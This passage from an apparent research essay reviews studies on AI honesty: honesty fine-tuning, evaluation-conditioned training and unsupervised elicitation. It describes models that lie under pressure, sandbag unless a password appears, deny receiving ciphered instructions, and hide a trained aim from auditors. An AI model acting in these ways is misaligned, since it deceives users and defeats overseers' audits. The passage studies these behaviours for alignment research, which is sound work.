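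The results are striking, but they do not meet the opening test. Every label marking an answer as true or false was correct, so the training contained no human mistakes for the model to copy or avoid. The model's instructions also stated the hidden objective, so anyone who read them would have given the same answer. The experiment shows that a habit of admitting errors can carry over from school questions to long tasks, but it could equally show that the model learned to give less weight to requests for secrecy.

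### Models that lie about what they know

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to the test in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They studied the company's Claude models in five settings where a model says things the researchers have reason to think it knows are false.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Answers questions wrongly when the user seems to intend harm | It answers the same questions correctly when the user doesn't |
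| MASK | Lies to suit a role, such as a campaign worker | It gives a different answer when nobody pressures it |
| Password Lock | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Obeys instructions in a cipher and denies receiving any | It obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
| Auditing game | Pursues a hidden aim that it learned in training and denies it | Certain unusual prompts make it describe the aim |

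In the first two settings, the model was the public Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the others, researchers had fine-tuned a model to behave this way. Methods for improving honesty could use only unrelated examples, not labels from these settings. The most successful examples paired a prompt that encouraged deception with an honest reply. In one, a mechanic's assistant is told to play down dangerous faults, but admits this when someone asks.

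| Method | Average share of honest answers |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on honest replies | 52% |
| The same fine-tuning plus a prompt asking for honesty | 65% |

Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text helped much less, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting how to lie. Adding a vector to the activations to push the model towards honesty helped somewhat, but less than the best fine-tuning. Training a separate persona to always tell the truth, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) also does, gave no clear gain over ordinary honesty training. That persona still lied sometimes, while the normal assistant became more honest.

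Password Lock is the setting most like learning from a fallible labeller. The model had learned to imitate a stronger model when given a password and a weaker one, Claude Haiku 3.5, otherwise. The weaker model corresponds to the fallible labeller, and the trained model's answers with the password show that it can do better. With the best intervention, it recovered 58% of its unlocked performance on new problems without the password, although it had not been trained on correct answers to them. This appears to be evidence that general honesty training can move a model from the labeller's answer towards its own.

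But adding random noise to the activations also worked extremely well in this setting. Noise has no particular connection to honesty, so the lock may just have been easy to break. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that without the password, the model might believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief. When they had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user claimed there was an error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also in 40% of the correct ones. If right and wrong solutions were equally common, about a third of these complaints would be about correct work.

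The cipher results are harder to explain as predictions of what a human would answer. Someone who can't read the cipher has no reason to doubt the model's denial, so a model that predicted that person's answer would keep denying. After the best intervention, the model correctly reported in one reply that its secret instruction was to treat each moment like high drama. The share of honest answers in this setting was close to or above 80%. However, the researchers knew the cipher and had taught it to the model, so we would also expect this result from a system that predicts a well-informed investigator's answers.

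Progress was slowest on the hidden aim, where honesty training raised the share of honest answers to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. This setting is closest to a real audit, because outsiders would have the least idea what the answer should be. How much the model knows about itself is also least clear here.

A stricter control would train one model on true answers and another on false ones in the same format. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes such an experiment. Some models learned to state the gender of a text's author correctly, and others learned to state it incorrectly. They then answered unrelated questions, including some on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The training changed their answers on censored subjects by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. A model can therefore seem more honest after training for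 reasons unrelated to whether the labels were true. This doesn't refute Anthropic's results, which came from training on examples that contained open confessions of deceit instead of plain facts.

### Asking for a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which appeared in August 2026, also tested its idea of labelling training examples by evaluator and then asking for a better one.

The first of the paper's two experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each with a label naming the slant. When the model was then asked for "unbiased" articles, an automated grader judged 64.8% of them even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Since shuffled labels didn't help, the improvement can't be explained by the extra text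 alone. But the original model scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. One explanation is that the model attributed the slant to the labels and kept more of its original behaviour, without extrapolating to a better evaluator. Whatever the explanation, the experiment doesn't meet the opening test, because it involves no fact that the model knew and the labeller got wrong.

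The questions in the second experiment do have correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B is given a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and has to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training.

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right, such as 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
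| Wrong, such as 3 + 4 = 8 | *s* | 1 |

After training, the researchers asked the model to answer for an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%. It approved 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. The model learned to use the labels well in six of the nine training runs, but stayed about as agreeable as before in the other three.

The rewards explain much of this without appealing to honesty. When *s* is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it. If the values of *s* are spread evenly, this is true of half the training examples. A model that reads the label can learn to reject wrong answers when the label is below 100% and accept them when it is above, and at 0% it keeps rejecting them. Without a label, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earn the same reward on average, which may be why those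 models ended almost where they started.

This method trains a model to predict an ideal evaluator rather than to report its own beliefs honestly. The model learns which answers suit a named evaluator, and the developers then change the name to that of an ideal one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the aim as drawing out what the model knows about an ideal evaluator. If "ideal" means never wrong, the model would give the same answers as an honest reporter, because its best guess at what such an evaluator would say is whatever it believes to be true. The answers could differ if, as the earlier counterexample allows, the model takes "ideal" to mean only the best evaluator in its data.

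The addition experiment doesn't distinguish between these readings, because none of its evaluators is mistaken about arithmetic. Even the most suggestible one only rewards agreement too generously. A better experiment would give every evaluator in training the same false belief, such as that 7 + 8 = 14, and leave that sum out of the training questions. The developers would mention the belief in the evaluators' descriptions, then ask the model for the strictest evaluator's judgment. If the model still accepted 14, it would be predicting an improved version of the evaluators it was trained on. If it rejected 14, it would be either acting as an honest reporter or predicting someone better at arithmetic.

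### When people are worse than the model

The most direct way to find questions that labellers get wrong is to choose a task that people do badly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task on which five human annotators were only 60% accurate. A method that used no external labels reached 80%, as good as training on the correct answers. This is fairly good evidence that a model can outperform its labellers by relying on what it already represents. Prompting with the human labels failed to bring out everything the model could do, which supports the worry about human answers.

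However, the method finds whichever distinction is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one between true and false. In another test, the developers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing. No model could have inferred that preference from the instruction, but the result shows that the method depends on the desired concept already being prominent.

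In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting truthful answers from language models on three challenges: data in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, training sets with unequal numbers of true and false statements, and questions to which the model had no well-defined answer. Some of the methods train on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

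In a language model, what people would say could plausibly be a more prominent feature than the truth. A model trained on human writing has constantly had to predict what people would say, and on most questions that answer is close enough to the truth to be mistaken for it. If the model represents both, a method that looks for the most prominent distinction could return the human answer, even without human labels.
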